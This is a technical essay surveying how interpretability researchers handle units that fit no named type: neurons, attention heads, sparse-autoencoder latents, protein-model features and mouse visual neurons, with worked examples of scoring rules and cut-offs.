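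A forced choice discards the information in the drop in scores. On 72.5% of the questions about new animals, the top score was below the 5th percentile of top scores for trained animals. A cut-off at that point would have assigned those questions to "none", but it would also have wrongly assigned 5% of the questions about trained animals to "none". Researchers who assign every neuron to its best-scoring type could also use a cut-off, or at least publish the winning scores.

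The coarser levels did better. The correct class had the highest score on 63.9% of the questions, where chance is 16.7%, and the correct choice between vertebrate and invertebrate had the higher score on 76.1%, where chance is 50%. When Guo and colleagues kept the first level but replaced the upper two with features from ordinary sparse autoencoders, accuracy on the six classes fell to chance, so the original result was not just due to choosing a similar animal at the first level. Class accuracy varied widely between animals. It was at least 99% for twelve of the 24 and averaged only about 28% for the other twelve. Most of the errors were on sparrows, owls, goldfish, cod, ants and slugs.

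A hierarchy can therefore place something that fits none of the narrow types. In a study of neurons, a unit that fits neither "years" nor "prices" could still be classified as responding to numbers, which is much more informative than "other". This works only if the broad type is on the list. All 24 new animals belonged to one of the six classes. If Guo and colleagues had asked about snakes, the answer could have been right at the vertebrate level, but every answer at the class level would have been wrong.

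Broad types can also pick up something irrelevant. In a parallel test on biographical facts, the correct middle-level category ranked first on 91.4% of questions about new relations, but "advisor", which belongs under education, mostly went under immediate family. The wording may have mattered more than the meaning, since "who is X's advisor" looks like a question about a relative.

### Protein features that match no database entry

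It is easy to check whether a list of animals is incomplete, but harder when nobody knows what a complete list would contain, as in biology. Protein language models treat a protein as a text whose tokens are amino acids, the small molecules that form the protein's chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on each of the six layers of a small version of one such model, ESM-2, which gave them 10,240 features per layer. They compared every feature with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database where curators record what is known about individual proteins, such as where a protein binds to a metal.

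A feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5 in two separate sets of proteins. F1 combines precision (how much of the feature's activity falls within the concept) and recall (how much of the concept the feature covers):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Whether a feature ends up in the leftover group can depend on how recall is defined. One feature activates on just two amino acids in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It activates in all 45 such domains in the test set, with perfect precision. But it covers only 1.1% of their amino acids, so ordinary recall would have given it an F1 of about 0.02 and put it in the leftover group, because it is much more specific than the concept on the list. Simon and Zou instead counted the share of domains in which a feature activates at least once, which raised its F1 to 1.

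Even with this more generous rule, fewer than 20% of the features across layers matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though the best layer reached about 25% (2,548 features). The unmatched features could detect real biology that isn't among the 433 concepts, or they could be patterns with no biological meaning, which any sparse autoencoder might produce.

The list has gaps. Simon and Zou left out concepts that were too rare in their sample to test. Biologists also identify new patterns slowly. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that, as of 2025, a database of short functional patterns called motifs contained only about 350. Labels are missing even for concepts that are on the list. One feature activates on a pattern called the Nudix box, and Swiss-Prot records the pattern in all but one of the proteins that activate the feature strongly. A second database,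 InterPro, lists a Nudix motif in that protein too, so the apparent error was a missing label in Swiss-Prot.

Sparse autoencoders can also find features in a model that has learned nothing. Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new sparse autoencoders on the shuffled model. None of the new features matched a biological concept, though hundreds responded to particular amino acids. This is good evidence that the concept matches in the original model come from what ESM-2 learned. But an unmatched feature is only weak evidence of learning, since the shuffled model produced many of them.

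A better test is whether a description of the feature predicts its behaviour on new proteins. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe 1,200 randomly selected features, then predict how strongly each would activate on proteins it had not been shown. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. The accuracy of the predictions hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot (a correlation of 0.11). If most unmatched features had no stable meaning, the predictions for them should have been much less accurate.

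The result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Claude had to predict only a feature's maximum activation in each protein, not where it occurred, and could use the protein's database record. Simon and Zou also excluded features that activated strongly on too few proteins, which are probably the hardest to describe. A low score wouldn't prove that a feature is meaningless. One coherent feature with weaker predictions detects a particular helical structure that has no Swiss-Prot label and occurs in proteins with very different functions, so the database record is not much help in predicting its activation.

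Tests that don't rely on written records would be more convincing. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) compared features with more than 20 sources of labels, and compared the three-dimensional shapes of the regions where each feature activates. In unlabelled proteins from environmental samples, 615 of 10,240 features (6%) consistently picked out regions of similar shape. These features must have some stable meaning, even if they have no name. The share of features with a stable meaning could be higher, because a feature can consistently detect something other than shape, such as a chemical property. The 6% is also a share of all features, so it doesn't give the pass rate for features that matched no label.

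Mutations offer another test. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* found that proteins lose more function in laboratory experiments when a mutation silences a labelled feature at more positions. Researchers could test unmatched features the same way. If mutations that silence an unmatched feature damage proteins more than comparable mutations do, the feature probably marks something the protein needs. The case for a gap in the list becomes weak if the feature's activations share no structure and no description predicts them. Interpreting a single feature can still take a specialist. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* found features that point to previously unknown candidates for stabilising a protein, but relied heavily on experts' manual analysis to interpret them.

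### Mouse neurons that responded to none of the images

Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty with real neurons. The Allen Institute for Brain Science surveyed the visual cortex of mice using calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when a neuron fires. The mice viewed moving stripes, still stripes, photographs of natural scenes and film clips. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch et al., 2021) reports that only about 10% of the neurons responded reliably to all four. The largest class of neurons responded reliably to none. The Allen team took this as a sign that many neurons may respond to more intricate visual features, or to something that isn't visual.

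*Model-based analysis of pattern motion processing in mouse primary visual cortex* reports that 42% of 4,088 neurons in anaesthetised mice responded to moving stripes or to plaids, which are two sets of stripes laid across each other. Some responded only to stripes and others only to plaids, so an experiment with stripes alone would have classed the plaid-only neurons as unresponsive.

Siegle and colleagues found that the recording method also affects the classification. They repeated it on 11,030 neurons that the Allen Institute had recorded with electrodes, using the same four kinds of images. For both imaging and electrodes, a neuron's reliability was the share of presentations of its preferred image that produced a clear response. An algorithm grouped neurons with similar reliabilities, and a group counted as responsive to a kind of image if its average reliability was above 25%. With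 electrodes, about 40% of the neurons were in the class that responded to all four kinds, and the class that responded to none was empty. When Siegle and colleagues raised the cut-off to 40%, the classes looked much as they had with imaging.

"Empty" is a little misleading here, because the classification used group averages, and a group that averages above 25% can include neurons below 25%. Still, the largest class in one dataset was absent from the other.

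One possible cause was that calcium imaging misses isolated spikes (single firings of a neuron). Siegle and colleagues tested this by converting the electrode recordings into simulated imaging data. Only 8% of the neurons switched between responsive and unresponsive to moving stripes, with about as many switching in each direction, so this was not the main cause. They concluded that the electrodes were missing quiet neurons, since an electrode can detect a neuron only when it fires. The number of neurons recorded implied a density of about 42,000 per cubic millimetre, but the known density is about 90,000. Electrodes therefore probably missed many of the neurons for which imaging had found no match. Electrodes can also mix in spikes from a neuron's neighbours, which makes an unresponsive neuron look responsive.

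This makes it likely that the unresponsive class is real and consists largely of quiet neurons, but it doesn't explain why they are quiet. They may need an image that nobody showed them, or they may have no stable preference. Showing the same neurons a much wider range of images, several times each, would help distinguish these explanations. A neuron that responds reliably to one of the new images was left over because the original selection didn't include an image that drives it. If a neuron's activity follows running or some other behaviour, its function may not be visual. Only neurons whose activity stays unrelated to anything researchers show or measure would be candidates for having no stable meaning, and another experiment might still find a meaning for them.

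Artificial networks make this easier to investigate. Researchers can record every unit, including those that show little activity, and they don't need to average over repeated trials because the same input normally produces the same activation. They can also search for an input that activates a particular unit, as the InceptionV1 team did with feature visualisation, instead of relying on the dataset to contain one.

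## Units that do several things at once

A unit can end up in the leftover group even when everything it responds to is on the list and appears in the test text. If it responds to two listed concepts, each accounts for only part of its activity, so it may score below the cut-off for both. In the invented layer, 70 neurons were labelled "other" because they met the cut-off for two or three types. Under some scoring rules, neurons like these meet it for none, and the scores then don't distinguish them from neurons that respond to nothing recognisable.

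### How a second function lowers the score for the first

Gurnee and colleagues used a rule of this kind on GPT-2. Besides the output-based roles, they wrote several hundred automated tests for what activates a neuron. Each test labels every token "yes" or "no", for instance according to whether it contains a digit or is all in capitals. The score is the share of the variance in the neuron's activation that disappears when the two groups of tokens are considered separately:

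score = 1 − [(1 − β) × σ²(no) + β × σ²(yes)] / σ²(all)

Here β is the fraction of tokens labelled "yes", and σ² is the variance of the activation over the tokens in brackets. The score is 1 if the label determines the activation exactly and 0 if the label does not help predict it.

Suppose a concept is present on 1% of tokens and raises a neuron's activation from 0 to 5, and that random noise adds a variance of 0.1. The jumps between 0 and 5 contribute a variance of 25 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.25, so the total variance is about 0.35. If we split the tokens by whether the concept is present, only the noise variance of 0.1 remains within each group, so the score is 1 − 0.1/0.35, or about 0.71.

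If the neuron responds equally to a second concept, also present on 1% of tokens but never on the same tokens as the first, the total variance rises to 0.59. In a test for one concept, the tokens labelled "no" include all those with the other concept, so their variance is still 0.35. The score drops to 0.41.

| Concepts the neuron responds to | Total variance | Score for any one concept | Score for "at least one of its concepts" |
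|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.22 | 0.91 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, only the one-concept neuron gets a type. The other two go under "other", although a full description predicts their activations better than those of the one-concept neuron. Even without noise, the two-concept neuron would score only 0.495. A neuron that responds equally to two equally common concepts cannot reach 0.5 on either if the concepts never occur on the same token.

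A neuron that responds unequally to two concepts may be classified as a one-concept neuron. If the second concept had raised the activation by 2 instead of 5, the neuron would have scored 0.64 for the stronger concept and 0.10 for the weaker one. It would then have been classified under the stronger concept alone, and its second function would have gone unrecorded. The named types therefore also include units with several functions.

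Researchers could test for combinations, but 300 tests can be combined into about 45,000 pairs and 330 million sets of four, and some of those would fit a neuron by chance. A regression that uses all the labels together would take less computation and would give 0.83 for the two-concept neuron, but researchers would also need to check it on fresh text.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the neurons most likely to have a single function. They compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points and kept the "universal" neurons, whose activations closely match those of some neuron in the other models. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as a neuron for one rare concept should be. For the other neurons, the summed input to the activation function roughly follows a bell curve, which is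 what many small, unrelated influences would produce. The tests would presumably have classified a much smaller share of these other neurons. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that many interpretable universal neurons also remain uncategorised, because automatic tests for topics are hard to write.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated phrases

Some real neurons respond to far more than four things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a search through the Pythia language models for neurons that each detect one of 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Many neurons seemed to be almost perfect detectors, activating on the compound but not on either word without the other. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also activated for a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

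A neuron's top examples can hide this variety. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to "prime factors" among many other phrases. When researchers ran it on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the letters "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe". An explainer model given only those 20 excerpts would probably describe the neuron as responding to a fragment of German.

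Common phrases far outnumber the neurons in a layer, so a network that detects most of these phrases has to use each neuron for several. A network can store more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which is called superposition. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes three neurons in the same layer that all respond to "social security" and mostly ignore phrases with only one of the two words. Each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text. Each neuron might therefore fail a test for "social security" that the three would pass as a group.

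A neuron can also have several functions when the network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. For example, with two neurons and two concepts, one concept might raise both activations while the other raises the first neuron's and lowers the second's. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but researchers can recover the concepts exactly by adding and subtracting the activations. The research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists this arrangement as one of three ways to get polysemantic neurons or heads without superposition. A large group of polysemantic leftovers therefore does not prove that the network has too few neurons for its concepts.

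Two recent methods divide a neuron's activity into parts and describe each part. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language-model agents to propose broad explanations, break them into simple components, group these into distinct "modes" and refine each description using the neuron's activations. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons into subunits, including 24 for a neuron in layer 16 of a small Gemma 3 model that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. This neuron had an automated interpretability score of 0.93 before it was split, so a high score does not guarantee a single function. The evaluation sampled subunits from this neuron and two others, and several responded to much narrower patterns, such as cell biology or sports scores.

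Finding narrower patterns is not enough to show that a neuron had several functions, because almost any collection of texts can be divided into more specific groups. The texts that activate a neuron for sport, for example, could be divided into football, tennis and golf. Groups that have nothing in common are stronger evidence, but someone still has to judge what counts as related.

### Attention heads with several roles

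An attention head outputs many numbers, so it has more room than a neuron for separate functions. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that helps continue sequences and also helps complete acronyms. After "the First Limited Corporation", for example, the text could continue the sequence with "Second" or give the acronym "FLC".

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimated how many of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads do more than one thing. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer and inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, so about 90% of the heads seem to do at least two things. The estimate depends on the researchers' judgement of which features are related, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some shared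 patterns.

One study tested a single attention head, the third in the eleventh layer, without using autoencoders. One set of prompts required the model to copy a digit from earlier in the text, and another required it to complete a web address. On both sets, removing this head did more damage than removing any other head in the layer. This is good evidence that the head has at least two functions, but the test did not cover whether other heads do too.

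The number of unclassified heads depends heavily on whether a head can have more than one role. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) reports separate statistical tests for each role in BERT, so one head could pass several. Averaged over four language tasks, only 9.37% of the heads had no role. This low figure is largely due to one very broad role, since 73.43% of the heads qualified as "delimiter" heads, which attend to the markers between pieces of text. On average, 70.9% of the heads with a syntactic role also had a local one (attending to nearby tokens), and a single-label scheme would have had to ignore one of the two.

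#### A census of attention in Mistral-7B

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) sorted attention rather than heads. For every token, a head spreads a fixed total of attention, its "mass", over that token and the earlier ones. Oskin ran Mistral-7B, which has 1,024 heads, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. He assigned each portion of mass to one of twelve operations, which fall into a few families, mostly according to which token received it.

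| Where the attention goes | Share of mass |
|---|---|
| The token itself and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, or the tokens next to them | 5.9% |
| Structure (sentence starts, numbers, matching quotation marks) | 5.8% |
| Unmatched: function words 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |

These shares leave out the attention on "sinks", tokens such as the start-of-text marker that receive a head's attention when there is nothing to bring over. Sinks took about 60% of all attention, so the unmatched part is 17.3% of the remaining 40%, or about 7% of the total. The unmatched part also has a clear description, since all of it falls on distant function words such as "the" and "of". Oskin suggests that these words act as anchors, which take up attention without contributing content.

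Heads are much harder to classify than attention mass. Oskin found one head that was nearly pure, 18 that were mixed and 1,005 (about 98%) that were diffuse, with no clear type. Only 17.3% of the mass was unmatched. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of its non-sink mass. Labelling each head by its largest operation would have classified 490 as readers of distant content, even though many of them give that operation less than half of their attention.

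Counting the distant function words as a thirteenth operation would reduce the number of diffuse heads to 932 and raise the number of mixed heads to 91. Giving the leftover mass its own category would therefore change how some heads are classified, though most would remain diffuse.

A head with this kind of spread can still have only one function. The census divides nearby text into bands, such as tokens 2–8, 9–16 and 17–64 back, so a head that gathers the topic of the last few sentences would read from all of them. When Oskin merged the operations into four families, 191 heads counted as nearly pure local readers and 159 mixed two families, but the other 674 still read nearby text, distant content and distant function words. These categories also describe where a head reads, not what it does with the information.

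An older rule shows how much the measure matters. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) counts a head in a translation model as "positional" if its strongest attention falls on the same relative position, such as the previous token, at least 90% of the time. A head could meet this condition with 30% of its attention on the previous token and the rest scattered, while the census would call it diffuse. (The positional heads in the 2019 work were much more concentrated than that, with an average maximum weight above 0.8.)

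#### GPT-J's mixed heads

A head's role is easier to identify on a single, well-understood task. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, adds two numbers *a* and *b*. GPT-J represents each number by its position on several circles, like the hands of a clock, and on a straight line that tracks its size. Some heads move the representations of *a* and *b* to the last token, neurons combine them into a representation of *a* + *b*, and other heads help turn this into the answer.

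Of GPT-J's 448 heads, Kantamneni and Tegmark selected the 20 that affected the answer most, which together had about 84% of the effect of all the heads. They gave each one a confidence score for the two roles:

- **Carrying *a* and *b*:** the share of the head's effect that passes through later components, multiplied by the share of its effect that *a* and *b* alone can reproduce.
- **Delivering *a* + *b*:** the share of the effect that goes straight to the output, multiplied by the share that *a* + *b* alone can reproduce.

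If half of a head's effect is direct and half indirect, the head can score at most about 0.5 for either role, however well it performs both. The two-concept neuron's scores fall for the same reason. Kantamneni and Tegmark classified 11 heads as carriers and five as deliverers, and called the four with the lowest confidence "mixed".

They wanted as few mixed heads as possible and chose four. With four, their simplified model of the heads reproduced almost 80% of the 20 heads' effect, compared with 70% with no mixed heads. Some improvement is unsurprising, because letting a head output all three representations gives the simplified model more freedom.

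Still, besides having low scores, the four heads are all in layers 15 to 18, after most of the carriers and before the deliverers. They receive information from carrier heads and earlier neurons, and pass *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* on to later neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark think they are the only heads that might help create *a* + *b*. If so, this small leftover group has its own role, between those of the carriers and the deliverers. The evidence is limited because heads with middling scores for both roles would be likely to have in-between properties anyway. The 428 heads that were never selected are a second, much larger leftover group, and the labels don't apply to them.

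### Sorting groups of neurons

The "social security" neurons suggest looking for groups with a clear function, even if their members have none. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, using ten million pieces of text:

1. For each text, they estimated how much every neuron influenced the predicted next token, by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the prediction to that activation. They kept the top five neurons in each layer.
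2. They linked two neurons if both were in the top five for the same texts far more often than their separate frequencies would explain.
3. An algorithm divided the resulting network into tightly linked "communities". They ran it at six levels of detail and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.
4. On ten million new texts, they tested whether each community caused the predictions.

A community passes the causal tests on a text if three conditions hold for some set of its layers. Removing the community must change the prediction a lot, removing nearly all the neurons in those layers must also change it a lot, and keeping the community while removing the other neurons must barely change it. In every case, a few neurons that are influential on a large share of all texts stay in place. Shilov and colleagues measured the changes by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are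 identical. They counted a change as large if it was at least 0.7 and small if it was at most 0.2.

One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model predict a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the prediction by a median of 4.99, while keeping them and removing almost all of the other 86,000 neurons in those layers changed it by 0.053. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference, because the others can compensate.

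Shilov and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, classify 5,281 communities. For each one, it saw up to 100 texts with the model's predictions before and after the removal of the community, and chose one main label. The labels belong to eight classes:

| Class | Example | Share of communities | Share of explained texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | completing "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
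| Token suppression | making "fraction" less likely | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | closing a parenthesis | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | promoting football vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | finishing a name from its first letters | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | adding two numbers | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | choosing a word that can follow "an" | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | no shared trigger or effect | 5.3% | 2.5% |

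The "other" class holds 5.3% of the classified communities, or about 280, a far smaller share than the 99.2% that Gerstner and Schütze found for single neurons in OLMo. But most of the leftovers had been excluded before classification, which covered only communities from one level of detail that had passed the causal tests on at least ten new texts. Neurons outside these communities were not classified.

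Communities at that level of detail explained the contribution of at least one layer on 5.7% of the new texts. The "other" class covered 2.5% of that share, while more than 94% of the texts had no explanation. Combining all six levels raised the explained share to 10.3%. Some of these texts probably passed by chance, because communities with shuffled members explained about 3% of texts in a separate comparison.

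The instructions to the classifier also kept "other" small. They allowed the "unclear" label only when nothing else fitted. The class has a second label, for communities that respond to one particular word but have varied effects. The instructions gave this label an expected frequency of about 1.5% and warned that a figure above roughly 10% would mean the criteria were being applied too loosely. The expected frequency came from a manual review of 1,378 communities, and these are reasonable ways to prevent lazy answers, but they make it difficult to treat 5.3% as an independent measurement. Some of the communities in "other" are also fairly well understood, since researchers know which word triggers them.

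Sorting communities doesn't fully solve the problem of multiple functions, because at each level of detail the algorithm puts a neuron in only one community, even if it takes part in several mechanisms. Shilov and colleagues point out that this can separate neurons that work together. Using several levels helps somewhat, because a neuron can then appear in different communities.

### Whether neurons are the wrong unit

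Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found evidence against one version of a common explanation for large leftover groups. The explanation is that neurons are the wrong units to sort, and that better units, such as the features of sparse autoencoders, would have clearer functions. The researchers compared circuits, which are the sets of units that a model needs for a particular task. If neurons were badly matched to the model's computations, a circuit should need many more neurons than autoencoder features.

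One study tested Llama 3.1 8B on a standard subject–verb agreement task, in which the model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". The researchers ranked the units by their estimated contribution, kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their average activation. With about 200 neurons kept, the model performed almost as well as with all of them, and fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of its ability. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller for the same performance.

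Arora and colleagues identified two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders over neurons. First, researchers had often represented neurons by a layer's output to the residual stream, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the earlier comparisons had used a less accurate method of estimating each unit's contribution. Switching to a more accurate one closed the remaining gap.

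On this task at least, neurons locate the computation as precisely as autoencoder features do, so the choice of unit can't be assumed to explain every neuron without a label. Some may just be poorly described. Shilov and colleagues mention a related proposal by Nick Cammarata, one of the InceptionV1 team, that much apparent polysemanticity comes from a neuron generalising across related patterns. If he is right, some neurons that seem to have several functions have a single function that researchers haven't recognised.

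Arora and colleagues showed that a task needs few neurons, but those neurons may be polysemantic and serve many other tasks. A neuron might help with verb agreement in one sentence and with chemical names in another, and a test of verb agreement would reveal only the first function. In the worked example, the two-concept neuron would look like a perfect one-concept neuron on any text without the second concept.

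Even a small circuit can leave most of its neurons unclassified. When Arora and colleagues traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer, mostly in the expected way. They left the other 234 neurons, 91% of the circuit, ungrouped. These neurons may have poor descriptions, several functions, or a supporting role that has little to do with Texas. Tracing them through many unrelated tasks would help distinguish these possibilities, because a neuron with one poorly described function should contribute similarly wherever it matters, while a polysemantic neuron's contribution should vary between tasks.

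## What remains unexplained when sparse autoencoders replace neurons

A neuron that mixes several functions is hard to classify, so researchers have tried separating the functions first and classifying the results. Sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for this, produce many units that are easier to name than neurons, but they also produce kinds of leftovers that can't arise when researchers classify neurons directly.

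### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

Let *x* be the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token, or for one position in an image. A sparse autoencoder converts *x* into a much longer list *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds *x* from *f*:

*f* = σ(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*

Each entry of *f* is the activation of one latent. Each column of the matrix *D* is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, *x̂*. The function σ sets most of the entries to zero. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make this loss as small as possible:

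loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *S*(*f*)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in proportion to the sum of the activations in the older ReLU design, and to the number of active latents in the newer JumpReLU design. The TopK design needs no penalty because σ keeps only the *k* largest entries.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers but represents three concepts, as directions 120 degrees apart. Each number changes with more than one concept, so neither detects a single concept. An autoencoder with three latents, one for each direction, can separate the concepts. If only the first concept is present, its latent scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the reconstruction is exact. If the first two concepts are present together, their latents score only 0.5 each, and the reconstruction is half as long as it should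 be. The method works best when few concepts occur at once.

If neurons look mixed because of superposition, an autoencoder with enough latents has room to give every feature its own latent. Work on superposition prompted researchers to try such methods, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's study of its Claude 3 Sonnet model, first published in 2024. As Paulo and Belrose (2025) recall in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, some researchers hoped to list all the features in a model this way, which would leave nothing over.

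### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on the same five layers that Olah's team had sorted in 2020. Curve detectors were a good test because researchers already knew them well. *Curve Detectors* had described ten neurons in mixed3b that each respond most strongly to one orientation and together cover all orientations. Gorton's autoencoder found latents that closely match these neurons, as well as curve detectors for orientations between the peaks of neighbouring neurons. (Gorton shows the gaps on circular plots and does not list the angles.) The two accounts are compatible because each neuron also responds to orientations near its peak, so ten neurons can cover the full circle without a detector centred on every part of it.

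Gorton confirmed the new detectors with the method researchers had used on the original neurons, showing the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii and measuring each response in standard deviations of the unit's activation. The new latents responded strongly to curves in the gaps.

The autoencoder also split up at least one neuron from the leftover group. Olah's team could not categorise neuron 44 in conv2d1. Gorton found that it combines brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. The last two were already named types in that layer, so the neuron was largely a mixture of known types.

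One neuron in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve latents and a double-curve latent that still responded to both. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger sparsity penalty, the double-curve latent weakened and the single-curve latents strengthened. That suggests the double-curve latent was a failure of the autoencoder, but it also means that the penalty helps determine which types exist.

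Gorton presents these results as examples from a very early study and does not count how many uncategorised neurons split into familiar parts. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) moves on to the layers that the 2020 team had not sorted, and also gives examples instead of a full taxonomy. The latents in the small branch of mixed4a seemed to respond to complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had suspected.

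### Latents that never activate

Bozoukov reports that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in an autoencoder from the Claude 3 Sonnet study were alive. The other 65% never activated. Unlike a dead neuron, which is part of the model, a dead latent is an unused slot in the researchers' tool.

The size of this group varies enormously. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with identical settings on several models. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins. They traced most of the difference to the average activation, μ. Before training, a latent with encoder weights *w* receives the input

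*w* · *x* = *w* · μ + *w* · (*x* − μ)

Part of a latent's value before the activation function is the same for every token, and the rest depends on the token. If one dimension of the input *x* is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1, a latent with a weight of −0.01 on that dimension starts at −10 for every token, and nothing in the text can raise it above zero. The latent then gets no training signal, so it can't improve.

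Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, the share of latents that are below zero on all of 100,000 tokens is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is about 0.001% for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15, which is roughly AlphaFold3's value. TopK increases the share of dead latents because a latent must also rank among the highest to be active. With 64 active latents out of 8,192, a similar formula predicts that about 98% start out dead when γ is 15. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ predicted the ranking of initial TopK death rates well (rank correlation 0.89).

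Subtracting μ from the activations before training reduced the initial share of dead latents from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, a protein language model. On ESM3, the corrected autoencoder also matched more biological concepts than an uncorrected one with four times as many latents. Dead latents can therefore leave nameable features undetected by using up the capacity needed to represent them. The usual remedy is an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss. It fails in the worst cases, but in many models dead latents have almost disappeared. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that, with such a term, no autoencoder had more than 3 dead latents out of 16,384 at any recorded checkpoint.

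### Latents that activate on a large share of tokens

Some latents activate on more than 10% of tokens, sometimes more than half, and it is hard to see what those tokens have in common. Researchers suspected that these "dense" latents were training defects, and some added penalties to get rid of them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether the training procedure produces dense latents by itself. They trained an autoencoder on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, found the directions that its dense latents span, and set that part of the model's activations to zero. Then they trained a new autoencoder on what remained. Dense latents should have come back if training alone produced them, but almost none did. When Sun and colleagues instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents reappeared.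 The results were similar for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

This is strong evidence that something in the model's activations causes dense latents, but not that each latent corresponds to a single feature. Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair represents the two halves of one line. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a group of dense latents could also span the right directions without any one of them matching a direction the model uses.

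They sorted the dense latents into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track | Cut-off | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | rank correlation beyond ±0.4 | text position in all layers, the others mainly before layer 10 |
| Context-binding | whichever idea is active in the current text | more than 75% of changed continuations change as expected | middle layers |
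| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | over 20% of encoder weight in those directions | mainly the last layers |
| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | at least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share it | last layer |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | prediction score (AUC) above 0.75 | early layers |
| PCA | the direction in which activations vary most | cosine above 0.75 | one pair of latents in most layers |

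The context-binding class shows that a latent can have a function and still be hard to label automatically. In one text, a pair of latents in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one of the two latents while the model was writing, then asked a second model which latent's examples the result resembled. The second model answered "unclear" 4% of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 71% of the time when they came from other texts.

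The PCA class is closer to a named leftover group. Its members share a direction, but Sun and colleagues could not readily interpret them. Some nullspace latents affect the model's confidence in its predictions, while removing others had a negligible effect.

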